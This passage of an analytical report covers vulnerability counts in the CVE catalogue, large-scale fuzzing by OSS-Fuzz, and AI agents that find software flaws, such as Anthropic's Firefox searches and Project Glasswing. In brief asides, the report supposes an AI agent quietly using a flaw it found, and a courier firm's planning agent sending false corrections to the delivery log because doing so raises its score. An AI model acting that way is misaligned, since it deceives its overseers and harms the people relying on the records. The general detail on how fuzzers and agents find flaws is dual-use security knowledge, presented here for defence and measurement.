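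The year's total passed both the February median and Gamblin's revised forecast in September. His new model predicted 5,593 records for November, and the actual number was three times as high. The total reached 109,348 in the first days of December, and at November's pace it will pass the top of the February interval around 20 December. Leverett had put the chance of exceeding that interval at 10%.

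Gamblin had warned that the revised figure assumed the current pattern of publication would continue. Such a forecast extrapolates from how people have searched for and filed flaws in the past, and contains no information about how many flaws there are to find. The February interval was useful mainly because it was wide.

### What moves the count besides the flaws

MITRE was the only organisation issuing CVE numbers from 1999 until 2016, when the programme decided to share the work, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Services Workshop* (2022). Leverett and colleagues counted 144 organisations authorised to issue numbers, known as CNAs, in November 2020. By May 2026 there were more than 500, according to the CVE Program's newsletter, *CVE Announce* (2026). A software maker that can issue its own numbers may file flaws that it would once have fixed without any record. Zero Day Clock, a public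 scoreboard of vulnerabilities and attacks, attributes part of the growth in yearly counts to this. Leverett and colleagues also found a clear rise in the yearly totals around 2017, just after the programme opened up, though the timing could be a coincidence. Some records from new CNAs replace ones that MITRE would have issued. MITRE's own output fell by 29% between early 2025 and early 2026 as other organisations took over work it used to do.

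A single organisation can change the yearly total. The Linux kernel project became a CNA in February 2024 and, as Epoch AI notes, began assigning CVE numbers to thousands of bug fixes that its developers had copied back into older versions. This practice is close to the stricter of Geer's two schools. It raised the totals for 2024 and 2025, although the kernel presumably had much the same bugs in March 2024 as in January, before the change.

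Patchstack, a company that handles flaws in add-ons for the website software WordPress, published 3,219 records in the first four months of 2025, about a fifth of the world's total. In the same months of 2026 it published 1,828, but this drop does not mean that WordPress add-ons became 43% safer. Patchstack also publishes in batches, including 268 records on one day in March 2026 and 248 on another.

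Old flaws can enter the count as new records, too. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, filed 785 records in the first four months of 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026. Gamblin attributes this increase to a larger team and a campaign to give CVE numbers to flaws that GitHub had already announced under its own numbering. VulnCheck, a security company that acts as a CNA of last resort, went from 26 records to 837. The filing practices of these two organisations were enough to account for the catalogue's entire net growth over this period. Together they added 4,339 records, while the whole catalogue grew by 4,323 in Epoch AI's data because declines at Patchstack and MITRE cancelled out the increases elsewhere.

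The same explanation doesn't work for the rest of the year. Gamblin expected GitHub and VulnCheck to publish about 10,800 records between May and December, or 1,350 a month. But the monthly total for all CNAs rose by 11,574 between April and November. Unless the two organisations published far more than he expected, most of that increase came from other CNAs.

The yearly count also depends on the rules for assigning CVE numbers. Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules* quotes the current rules for flaws that affect several products. If the products are vulnerable because they share a piece of code, they share one number. If they don't share the code, each should get its own, and a CNA that isn't sure should also issue separate numbers, which tends to raise the count. Two CNAs can also number the same flaw without noticing, and the total then falls when the programme rejects the duplicate.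 Poleg rereads the latest three months of data on every update because late records and rejections keep changing the counts.

The yearly count also depends on how much software is in use. Leverett and colleagues cite work by O'Donnell which found that vulnerabilities rise with market share. This is partly because more popular programs attract more searchers. People also keep writing code, and more code at the same flaw density means more flaws. Computer Weekly says that "vibe coding", in which people have an AI model write their programs, probably had some effect on the 2025 total.

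The remaining influence is how much money and effort people put into searching, which changed a great deal in 2026. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), an article from Cisco's security research group, reports that Microsoft's monthly security release had averaged about 100 advisories before June. It contained 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Dontje credits new AI models, although how much of the worldwide rise they caused is disputed. If each advisory corresponds to one CVE record, Microsoft accounts for a little over a tenth of the increase in the monthly total between April and October.

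### Why earlier counts were a floor

Code cannot have become several times worse in a year, because most of the code in use in 2026 was already in use in 2025. If the amount of code grew by a fifth, nobody retired any, and people searched for flaws and filed them exactly as before, the new code would need about 17 times as many flaws per line as the old code for the monthly count to reach 4.3 times its 2025 average. Google's finding that new code has the most vulnerabilities makes some difference plausible, and careless use of AI to write programs may have widened it, but a 17-fold difference is still very hard to believe.

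According to Dontje, most newly published vulnerabilities come from old code in well-known products, some of it decades old. This is one company's judgement, not a full count, but it fits the arithmetic. Most of the jump must therefore reflect more searching, better searching and more filing.

A large share of the flaws published in 2026 were therefore already in deployed software in 2025, when the catalogue didn't list them. The 2025 total was only a minimum, and the true number could have been higher by any amount. The total was too low by a factor of at least two as an estimate of how many flaws there were to find in a year.

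The argument has two weaknesses. GitHub's older flaws were missing from the catalogue but already public, so they are evidence of incomplete records rather than undiscovered flaws. And if many of the Linux entries are ordinary bugs that nobody could use to break a security rule, the minimum number of real vulnerabilities is somewhat lower than the count suggests. Neither weakness comes close to explaining a rise from 4,000 records a month to 17,000.

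The 2026 total is also a lower bound, for the same reason, and the catalogue cannot show how far it falls below the true number. If November turns out to be the start of a levelling-off, it could mean that searchers were running out of flaws to find, or only that they, or the people who check and publish their reports, had reached the limit of what they could handle.

### What the catalogue leaves out

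Nobody records how many lines of code the catalogue covers, so we can't calculate a flaw density from the 47,801 records, and the yearly count could rise even while flaws per line fall. The count also doesn't reflect how widely a flawed program is used. Dontje recalls that Log4j, a component that records events in other programs, was present in nearly every organisation's systems when attackers began exploiting a flaw in it. That flaw has one record, the same as a flaw in the courier log would have.

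The yearly counts omit unreported flaws by design. Under the CVE Program's older *CVE Counting Rules*, a CVE Numbering Authority did not assign numbers to flaws that were meant to stay private, and the current rules still require that someone has disclosed the flaw or is expected to. The counts therefore exclude flaws that a developer quietly fixes or an attacker keeps for later use. They would also exclude a flaw that an AI agent found during its work and used without telling anyone.

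The catalogue is least complete for software that an organisation writes for itself or runs only on its own machines. The 2024 CVE rules apply to cloud services, and the programme has a tag for flaws in services that only the provider hosts. But a provider that repairs its own server has little reason to publish a record, because its customers have nothing to install. The systems that route a city's traffic or settle a bank's payments may contain a lot of this code. For an agent working inside such a system, flaws in that code could matter more than most of the 106,057 in the catalogue, but the yearly count contains almost no evidence about them.

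## What large-scale fuzzing has found

Fuzzing is the automated testing of programs on generated inputs. The effort put into it is partly documented, whereas nobody knows how much searching produced a year's CVE records. Google has fuzzed open-source projects for free since December 2016 through a service called OSS-Fuzz, and outsiders can count its projects, builds and bugs.

### How a fuzzer searches

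Suppose the courier firm wants to fuzz the part of its delivery log that reads messages from drivers' handsets. A programmer compiles the program with extra instructions that record which branches of the code each message reaches, then gives the fuzzer a few valid messages, called seed inputs. The fuzzer picks one, mutates it, for example by flipping a few bits or by inserting or deleting a block of data, and runs the program on the result. If the mutated message reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it to mutate again later. Otherwise it discards the message. Ding and Le Goues call this a genetic search in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*. It is related to the method that produced Feldt's brake controllers, but it selects inputs that reach new code.

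Keeping the inputs that reach new code greatly reduces the number of tries a fuzzer needs. Suppose the log checks the first three bytes of each message one at a time and rejects the message unless each has a particular value. A random guess at all three is right about once in 256³ tries, or about 17 million. A coverage-guided fuzzer can detect when the first byte is right, because the program then runs the second check. It therefore needs about 256 tries for each byte, or 768 in all, if it mutates only the byte being checked.

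A crash is the simplest sign of a bug, but many memory errors corrupt data without stopping the program. Fuzzing teams therefore build the test version with sanitizers, which report certain faults as soon as they happen. AddressSanitizer detects reads and writes outside the memory a program has reserved. Other sanitizers detect use of memory the program never filled, arithmetic with undefined results, and two parts of a program changing the same data at once. The fuzzer also reports inputs that take too long or use too much memory.

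One bug can produce thousands of crashing inputs. ClusterFuzz, the Google system that runs OSS-Fuzz, discards duplicates, shortens the crashing input, and searches earlier versions for the change that introduced the bug. It then files a report and later reruns the input to check whether the developers have fixed the bug. *ClusterFuzz Fuzzing At Google Scale* (Arya, 2019) reports that people still had to write the fuzzers and fix the bugs, but that ClusterFuzz automated everything else. Google has since begun to automate the fixing too. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) announced that an AI agent would write patches for memory-safety bugs that OSS-Fuzz finds in C and C++ projects.

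### A harness for each entry point

A library such as libpng, which reads PNG images, runs only when another program calls it. Fuzzing it therefore requires a small program, called a harness or fuzz target, that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the library in a form it accepts. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) gives the example of a libpng harness that loads and processes the generated bytes as a PNG file. The fuzzer can test only the code that the harness's calls reach. A harness for the courier firm's handset messages would not test the page where customers look up parcels, which would need its own harness.

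Harnesses can also stop working. OSS-Fuzz rebuilds each project once a day by default (*Raise or Check?*, 2026), and if the build fails, the newest version gets no fuzzing (*Keeping Fuzzers on Duty*, 2026). *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nourry and colleagues found build failures in about 9.4% of OSS-Fuzz projects. The number of enrolled projects therefore overstates how many Google is fuzzing on a given day.

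### Totals since 2017

Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that, after five months, the service was trying 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs. Google (2019) published a second count, and the latest precise totals on its *OSS-Fuzz* project page are from May 2025. In July 2026, Kilian and Ingram gave only a rough figure of "tens of thousands of bugs".

| Date | Projects | Bugs | Vulnerabilities | Source |
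|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 47 | over 1,000 | 264 (potential) | Chang and colleagues |
| February 2019 | over 160 | over 11,000 | not given | Google |
| October 2020 | 316 | 23,907 | not given | Ding and Le Goues |
| August 2023 | 1,000 | not given | over 10,000 | *Not In My Git Yard* |
| May 2025 | 1,000 | over 50,000 | over 13,000 | Google |

About a quarter of the bugs OSS-Fuzz found counted as vulnerabilities, both in 2017 and in 2025, far more than the 1% to 5% that Alhazmi and colleagues thought typical of software defects in general. The method probably explains the difference, because sanitizers look for the kinds of memory errors that attackers use, and fuzzers don't report trivial defects such as misspelled text. OSS-Fuzz also applies the vulnerability label automatically, and an outsider may be unable to trigger the flaw in the software as people run it.

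OSS-Fuzz's monthly bug yield has grown much more slowly than the service itself. Ding and Le Goues counted roughly 650 bugs a month between February 2019 and October 2020. Shirai and colleagues counted 68,495 reports up to June 2025, which implies about 800 a month since October 2020. Over the same period the number of projects grew from 316 to about 1,300, and by 2023 the service was running on 100,000 virtual machines, according to Google. The comparison is rough because Ding and Le Goues could see only public reports. It is consistent, though, with a study by Keller and colleagues, cited by Shirai and colleagues, which found that the discovery rate fell over time in most projects. Those projects may have had fewer bugs left, or their harnesses may have had little new code left to reach.

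Google also fuzzes its own software. ClusterFuzz had found more than 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser by February 2019, and about 27,000 in Google's software as a whole by February 2023. *Episode 9* (Taylor, 2019), a guide for Chrome developers, explains that ClusterFuzz sets a bug's severity based on the type of crash and its location. It rates one common memory error "high" inside a sandbox, which limits what the faulty code can do to the rest of the computer, and "critical" in the main browser process, which has no sandbox.

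A similar system called syzbot tests operating-system kernels, the core programs that control a computer's hardware. Ding and Le Goues cite a study of 2,269 bugs that syzbot found in Linux, FreeBSD, NetBSD and OpenBSD. Developers took a median of 38 days to fix the Linux bugs and under 20 days for the others. Another team fuzzed Linux kernels for businesses and found 132 bugs, but could reproduce only 41 of them. Many were lockups and deadlocks, in which parts of the kernel wait for each other. These faults can depend on timing as well as on the input.

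### What kinds of bugs turn up

In 2021 Ding and Le Goues published the first large study of these bugs. They collected 23,907 public reports from May 2016 to October 2020 and sorted them by type of fault. About 52% mainly threatened availability, meaning the program froze, crashed or ran out of memory. Another 23% were signs of faulty logic, such as a number too large for its storage space or a division by zero. About 14% could expose the contents of memory. Only 2% were writes past the end of a block of memory, the type most likely to let an attacker run code.

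Ding and Le Goues found that only 98 of these bugs, or 0.4%, had records in the public CVE catalogue. Even among the dangerous writes just mentioned, only 40 of 438 had a record. These counts include only records that linked to the OSS-Fuzz report, so the true numbers could be somewhat higher. But outsiders who found the same flaws independently may have filed some of the 98.

If about a quarter of the 23,907 bugs were vulnerabilities, as in the other counts, OSS-Fuzz had found about 6,000 vulnerabilities, or roughly 60 for every bug that Ding and Le Goues could match to a CVE record. So the yearly CVE totals for that period probably left out thousands of flaws that developers already knew about. According to *Raise or Check?*, OSS-Fuzz now publishes its security bugs automatically in a separate database called OSV. That doesn't add them to the CVE totals.

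OSS-Fuzz detected bugs a median of 5 days after they were introduced, and the bugs that developers fixed took a median of 5.3 days to fix. Of all the bugs, 22% were still unfixed, and had been for a median of 437 days. Many of these were "flaky" bugs, which the same input does not always trigger, and some may not have been faults in the software.

Keller and colleagues, by contrast, put the median life of a bug found by fuzzing at 324 days. The two studies dated the bugs differently. Ding and Le Goues dated each bug from the build where ClusterFuzz first located the fault, so an old flaw exposed by a new harness could look new. The longer figure is probably the better estimate of how long users ran the faulty code.

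Shirai and colleagues' later study covers 61,444 bugs and 999,248 builds from 559 projects, and compares six programming languages. They used only closed reports from projects with at least ten bugs, which excluded more than half of the 1,311 projects then enrolled. When long fuzzing finds almost no bugs in a project, they think a faulty set-up or a harness that reaches too little code is a more likely explanation than good code.

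In the typical project, fuzzing found about one bug for every 50 builds. The median rate was slightly higher for C++ and Rust, at one in 40, and lower for Python, at one in 71. But OSS-Fuzz labelled under 10% of the Rust bugs as vulnerabilities, compared with about 23% for C and C++. Java had the highest share, at 46%, though nearly all of its vulnerabilities were of medium severity.

Multiplying these rates gives Rust projects less than half as many vulnerabilities per build as C++ projects, a much smaller advantage than the thousandfold one Vander Stoep reported for Android. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Vander Stoep counted only memory-safety flaws and divided them by lines of code. Shirai and colleagues also left out projects with few bugs, so they may have excluded the cleanest Rust code.

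Their data also give a very rough estimate of bugs per line. The C++ projects averaged 179 bugs each, and the median C++ project had about 126,000 lines. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 1.4 bugs per KLOC, more than twice Coverity's 0.61 for open-source code. But a few very large projects probably raise the average bug count, and the count covers several years of changing code, so the density at any one time would be lower.

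### The cost of the next bug

Running the same fuzzer on more machines finds known bugs faster but is an inefficient way to find new ones. Böhme and Falk (2020) drew this conclusion in *Fuzzing* from more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But each doubling adds only about as many new bugs as the doubling before it, or fewer, so the number of machines needed to find each further bug rises exponentially.

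Their explanation uses a simple model in which the fuzzer draws inputs at random. If pᵢ is the chance that one input triggers bug i, the expected number of different bugs found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Each term is the chance that at least one of the n inputs triggers that bug. The total grows slowly if a few bugs are easy to trigger and a great many are extremely hard.

For example, suppose that one machine tries a million inputs a day. The easiest bug in a program turns up once in a million inputs on average, the next once in two million, the next once in four million, and so on without end. The formula then gives these results:

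| Machines | Time to do what one machine does in a day | Bugs expected in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 1.5 |
| 2 | 12 hours | 2.4 |
| 4 | 6 hours | 3.3 |
| 8 | 3 hours | 4.3 |
| 16 | 1.5 hours | 5.3 |
| 1,024 | 84 seconds | 11.3 |

Doubling the number of inputs gives each bug the chance of being found that the next easier bug had before, so the expected number of bugs found rises by about one. Finding that extra bug takes 8 more machines when 8 are already running, and 512 more when 512 are running.

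This helps a defender who searches first and fixes the bugs found. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google no longer finds bugs with 25,000 machines, so it uses 100 times as many for a month, and finds and fixes five critical bugs. An attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines, another hundredfold increase, would find at most five more in a month.

The evidence is better for code coverage than for vulnerabilities. Böhme and Falk counted vulnerabilities directly only in a benchmark of 25 programs, each with at least one known flaw. They also simulated the extra machines by dividing the times in their recorded runs, which assumes that machines share every useful input instantly. In practice sharing takes time, so more machines would be needed. Even without that delay, some results were worse than exponential. For the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes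 than eight did.

The result also depends on how much the bugs differ in their chance of being triggered. If all the remaining bugs were equally easy to trigger, a moderate increase in machines would find most of them at about the same time. Each doubling of machines can also find many bugs, about 30 if the example program had 30 at each level of difficulty. A program can therefore contain a very large number of flaws even when each new one takes more computing to find.

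Several practitioners told Böhme and Falk that a better fuzzer would help more than extra machines. One of them, Cornelius Aschermann, said better mutations and feedback can reduce the effort needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. The exponential law applies to a fixed fuzzer and a fixed harness, and changing either can make it easy to find bugs that were almost impossible to find before.

### What fuzzers miss

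GStreamer, which plays audio and video on many Linux computers, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a researcher at GitHub Security Lab found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* attributes the missed bugs to poor coverage, as GStreamer had two active fuzzers that reached about 19% of its code. By comparison, the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers, and the compression library bzip2 had 93% coverage.

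The researcher also changed the inputs. An MP4 video consists of nested boxes, each of which has its size recorded in the file. If a fuzzer inserts a few bytes into one box, the recorded sizes of that box and every box around it become wrong. GitHub's *Uncovering GStreamer secrets* describes a program that built about 4 million small files with correct sizes, which helped find some of the most interesting flaws. The 29 flaws varied in severity. Twelve were reads outside a block of memory, and seven were errors that usually just crash the program. The search covered only two sets of plugins from a library with more than 300 parts. GStreamer's developers were still publishing new batches of security fixes in April 2026, according to a mailing-list message by Solar Designer (2026).

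Even a well-covered program may depend on code that nobody fuzzes. Fuzzers reached about 60% of the code in Poppler, the library that Ubuntu's document viewer uses to show PDF files. The viewer also came with DjVuLibre, a library for an older document format, but the OSS-Fuzz build left it out. GitHub's researchers found a critical flaw in DjVuLibre that let an attacker take over the computer when the user opened a malicious file. In Exiv2, which handles the data stored with photographs, flaws survived more than three years of fuzzing. GitHub attributes this to researchers concentrating on code that reads files and neglecting code that writes them.

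Newly written code gets little coverage too. Shirai and colleagues found that in the median C, C++, Java or Rust project, fuzzers ran less than 10% of the lines that developers had just changed. Yet 77% of about 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs came from recent changes, according to a study by Zhu and colleagues that Shirai's team cites.

Writing more harnesses is slow, so in 2023 Google began using language models to write them. By November 2024 these harnesses had led to the discovery of 26 vulnerabilities, including one that had been in OpenSSL for two decades (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*). SC Media reports that the models had increased coverage in 272 C and C++ projects. If the 26 vulnerabilities came from those projects, that is about one for every ten projects. The OpenSSL flaw was a write outside a block of memory, but The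 Hacker News (2024) gives its severity as only 4.3 out of 10, so its age is better evidence of gaps in testing than of danger.

A more recent campaign targeted the libraries used by Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* reports that the team generated 472 new harnesses for 58 of these libraries in 2026 and filed 30 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Maintainers had confirmed 16 of them by the time of the report. Google had already been fuzzing Chrome for many years, so a lack of computing power is unlikely to explain why these flaws had survived.

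The same team rejected another 52 crashes that failed its checks, so most of the crashes it examined were unusable. Kilian and Ingram, however, say that OSS-Fuzz has a "near-zero false positive rate". Both can be right, because a reproducible crash may still come from a mistake in the harness or from a sequence of calls that no real program makes. In an audit of 586 existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses, FuzzingBrain proposed 53 fixes and caught 14 false positives. An estimate of flaws that an outsider could use should exclude such crashes.

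A fuzzer can run a line of code many times without finding the bug in it. In GitHub's example, a fuzzer ran a function 1,910 times without error, although the function divides by zero for one input value. Coverage showed the line as tested, so nothing guided the fuzzer towards that value. Ordinary coverage also doesn't record the order in which parts of a program run, so a fault that appears only after an unusual sequence of steps can stay hidden.

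Size and time limits hide other bugs. The fuzzer AFL accepts inputs of up to 1 MB by default, but one flaw in the library libxml2 needs an input larger than 2 GB. Fuzzers commonly allow a program between 1 and 10 milliseconds per input. A GitHub researcher found a flaw in Poppler that took 12 hours to trigger, so it would also be impractical for most attackers to use.

Logic errors are even harder to find, because the program may do the wrong thing without any sign of trouble. The courier firm's log accepts corrections from anyone, and a fuzzer could send it false corrections for years without causing a crash. Fuzzing can find such errors if a programmer knows what the correct result is and adds a test for it. Chang and colleagues mention an arithmetic error in OpenSSL, and FuzzingBrain found a case where V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, behaved inconsistently. The courier firm's planning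 agent wouldn't need such a test, because a successful change to the delivery times would improve its score.

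## What AI models have found by reading and testing code

A programmer reading the courier firm's code would soon see that it never checks who sent a correction to the delivery log, a flaw that fuzzing alone would not reveal. Since 2024 several companies have built systems in which a language model reads code for possible flaws, then runs the program to check whether they are real. These systems have found thousands of flaws, some in code that people had fuzzed for years.

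### How such a search runs

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a fairly simple method they used at the AI company Anthropic. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, and a model rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes data from the internet or handles logins gets a 5. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, starting with the highest-rated files. Each copy gets a different file, because otherwise they might find the same bug hundreds of times.

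Each copy, or agent, reads the code, guesses at a flaw and runs the program to test the guess. It can add debugging output and try again as needed. It then reports either no bug or a bug with an input that demonstrates it. Another agent reviews the report and discards bugs that are real but would affect hardly anyone.

A fuzzer would miss the courier firm's 255-minute bug. It may well send the log a delivery time of 256 minutes, but the program stores a 0 without crashing or running any new code, so the fuzzer discards the message. An agent that reads the file can see that the storage space is too small, guess what value 256 will be stored as, and send one message to check.

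Running the program is essential to the method. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had earlier asked GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to look for flaws in risky code just by reading it, but they produced too many false alarms to be useful. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits the later improvement partly to agents that can test their own guesses. Mozilla built its system on its existing fuzzing machines, and the agents rely on the same sanitizers as fuzzers to detect memory errors.

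Relying on sanitizers affects which flaws get counted. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a sanitizer can confirm them, so their results are weaker evidence about faulty logic. Models do find logic errors, though. Anthropic (2026) lists a CVE record for a flaw in the chat program Rocket.Chat that let an outsider bypass the login and get an administrator's permissions. This flaw resembles the one in the courier log, which doesn't check who sends corrections.

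### Big Sleep and the DARPA contest

Google's agent Big Sleep found its first real-world vulnerability by November 2024, according to Google's *A summer of security*. In 2025, using a lead from Google's threat researchers, it found a critical flaw in the database program SQLite that only attackers knew about. Google's first public list of Big Sleep's discoveries contained 20 flaws, according to Particle.news' *Google Publishes First 20 Vulnerabilities Found by Big Sleep AI*.

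The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, gives a better idea of the effort involved. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched open-source programs for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of these, or 86%, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier.

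In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same planted flaws. It found 34 of them, 30 of the 40 in C programs and 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The AI systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. For 15 of these, the organisers had shown the teams the recent change that contained the flaw, which narrowed the search. Some flaws could be triggered only by a valid PDF or spreadsheet, or by correctly compressed data, which random changes to an input almost never produce.

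The AI systems also missed some flaws that the fuzzer found, mostly for mundane reasons such as running out of disk space or using the wrong sanitizer. Both methods missed the same two flaws, which required working through encryption or similar calculations that the models kept getting wrong.

The organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, so they could calculate the share that the systems found, which is impossible with natural flaws. But the 86% can't be assumed to hold for natural flaws, because the organisers wrote most of the planted ones by hand and meant some to be easy to find so they could test how well the systems repaired them.

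The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects. DARPA says the systems analysed 54 million lines of code, but this apparently counts each version of a program separately. The 24 code bases that Zhang and colleagues list total about 9.6 million lines, which gives a yield of two or three real flaws per million lines. Computing and models cost $359,000 in total, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, or between $14,000 and $20,000 per real flaw. These figures overstate the cost of finding a real flaw, since the teams spent much of the money finding and repairing planted ones.

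After the final, DARPA paid the teams up to $10,000 per project to find and fix flaws in important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

### Firefox: 22 flaws, then 271

In early 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for flaws for two weeks. After twenty minutes, the model reported a serious memory error in the browser's JavaScript engine. It searched nearly 6,000 files in total, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. These included 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth as many as the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

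Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 reports were true positives, meaning that the bugs were real. About one in five of the reported bugs was a vulnerability, so counting all 112 as vulnerabilities would overstate the number about fivefold. That share is close to the one in four bugs that OSS-Fuzz labels as vulnerabilities.

Mozilla then ran its own search of Firefox using Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic introduced in April 2026. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 of the bugs found, of which Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that normal browsing could trigger the bug. Mozilla assigns it based on the type of crash and generally doesn't check whether anyone could build an exploit. Some of the bugs would help only an attacker who had already used another flaw to take over the part of the browser that displays web pages.

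Both the model and the search method had changed when the count rose from 22 to 271. Anthropic's staff ran the first search, while Mozilla ran the second with a system it had spent weeks adjusting to its own code. Anthropic presents the rise as evidence of the new model's ability, while Mozilla credits both the better models and its own better methods.

A test by Carlini and colleagues partly isolates the effect of the newer model. They ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points to programs in OSS-Fuzz. Opus 4.6 produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes, while Mythos Preview produced about 600, a little over twice as many, and its crashes were more severe. The test held the number of runs constant but not their cost, and the ratio could be different in Firefox. Still, the result suggests that much of the twelvefold rise came from more searching and a better system around the model.

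Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of them. Mozilla's own use of fuzzing and other older techniques found about 37, which is more than a typical month's total in 2025. The older methods were still finding bugs, and the models' finds added to theirs.

Some of the bugs were very old, including one that had been in Firefox for 20 years. Another, which fuzzers had missed for years, occurs when a table has more than 65,535 rows, because the row count no longer fits in the space reserved for it, much like the courier firm's 256 minutes. Mozilla says it has not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs.

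Very little of what AI models have found appears in the CVE catalogue. Mozilla grouped 316 bugs it found internally, using AI and other methods, into three CVE records. If it had filed one record for each bug, the worldwide total of CVE records for April 2026 would have been more than 5% higher.

### What a search costs

Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total of under $20,000. The most serious flaw it found was 27 years old and let an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts ordinary internet connections. The flaw depended on a number so large that the program's comparisons contradicted each other, which led the program to a step that should have been unreachable.

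The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the fair price is the cost of the whole search. The search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were about 40, that is one finding for every 25 runs, at an average cost of $500 each.

Several hundred runs of Mythos Preview on FFmpeg, which many services use to process video, cost about $10,000. Fuzzers had already tested FFmpeg so heavily that researchers have written whole papers about how to fuzz it. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in it. Triggering the flaw takes a video frame divided into far more pieces than any normal video uses. Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical and think it would be hard to exploit.

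These prices come from searches that Anthropic chose to describe, and other users may get less for their money. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, a security company, told Cybersecurity Dive that a firm might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on a model and end up with bugs of little interest. The totals also don't show how quickly the returns fell. If the last hundred runs on OpenBSD found as many new flaws as the first hundred, many more probably remain, but if they found almost none, then this model, used in this way, was close to its limit.

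### Project Glasswing and the disclosure funnel

In April, Anthropic started a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations to search their own software, rather than releasing the model to the public. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. These are the partners' own counts, and most of the details are not public.

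Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, and publishes a count of what happens to the findings. These were the figures on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone checks it |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | Mainly findings rated high or critical |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | Also duplicates, and bugs that maintainers will not fix |
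| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after review and 3,225 without it, in 680 projects |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | Any report that got a response |
| Patched | 629 | Fixes released, though users may not have installed them |
| Given a CVE record | 230 | Another 503 GitHub advisories, some for the same findings |

The figures don't form a simple funnel. Almost two-thirds of the reports went to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for that. Thousands of confirmed findings had not gone to maintainers. Some were duplicates, and others were waiting because Anthropic and the firms could not keep up.

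The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. That rate may not hold for all 37,966 candidates, because the reviewed findings weren't a random sample. Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious, and the rest could be wrong more often. The definition of "confirmed" is also generous, since it includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings, such as real bugs in code that outsiders can't normally reach (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

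The models' severity ratings were less reliable than they first seemed. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers had agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of 198 cases. By late May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

Duplicates make up 22.5% of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings that it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 1,654 duplicates and gives this as 4.4% of all candidates, but that percentage understates the problem because Anthropic marks duplicates only in the ledger. Anthropic removed so many duplicates from its totals that the number of reported findings was lower in November than in October.

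If half of the unreviewed candidates are false and 22.5% of the real findings at every stage are duplicates, a rough calculation leaves about 17,000 distinct flaws. That is less than half the headline number, but still a great many for one company's search of open-source code. Some of them would be bugs that no outsider could reach.

The count of 629 patches is the safest figure, because a maintainer judged each bug worth fixing. It will probably rise, since maintainers need time and many have more reports than they can handle. VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes, perhaps because it includes only those marked in the public ledger. It has found just 15 new fixes since September, while Anthropic has added nearly 12,000 candidates.

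VulnCheck attributes 442 CVE records to Anthropic. That is more than Anthropic itself lists but only about 0.5% of the records published in 2026, so Anthropic's open-source search accounts for almost none of the year's increase in CVE records. Glasswing partners who searched their own products may account for much more of it.

In October, Anthropic began sending unreviewed reports to any open-source project that signs up for them, according to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026). The maintainers now do the checking, and they may apply a stricter standard than the outside firms do. For example, the maintainers of the file-transfer tool curl decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities.

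### Counts from other teams

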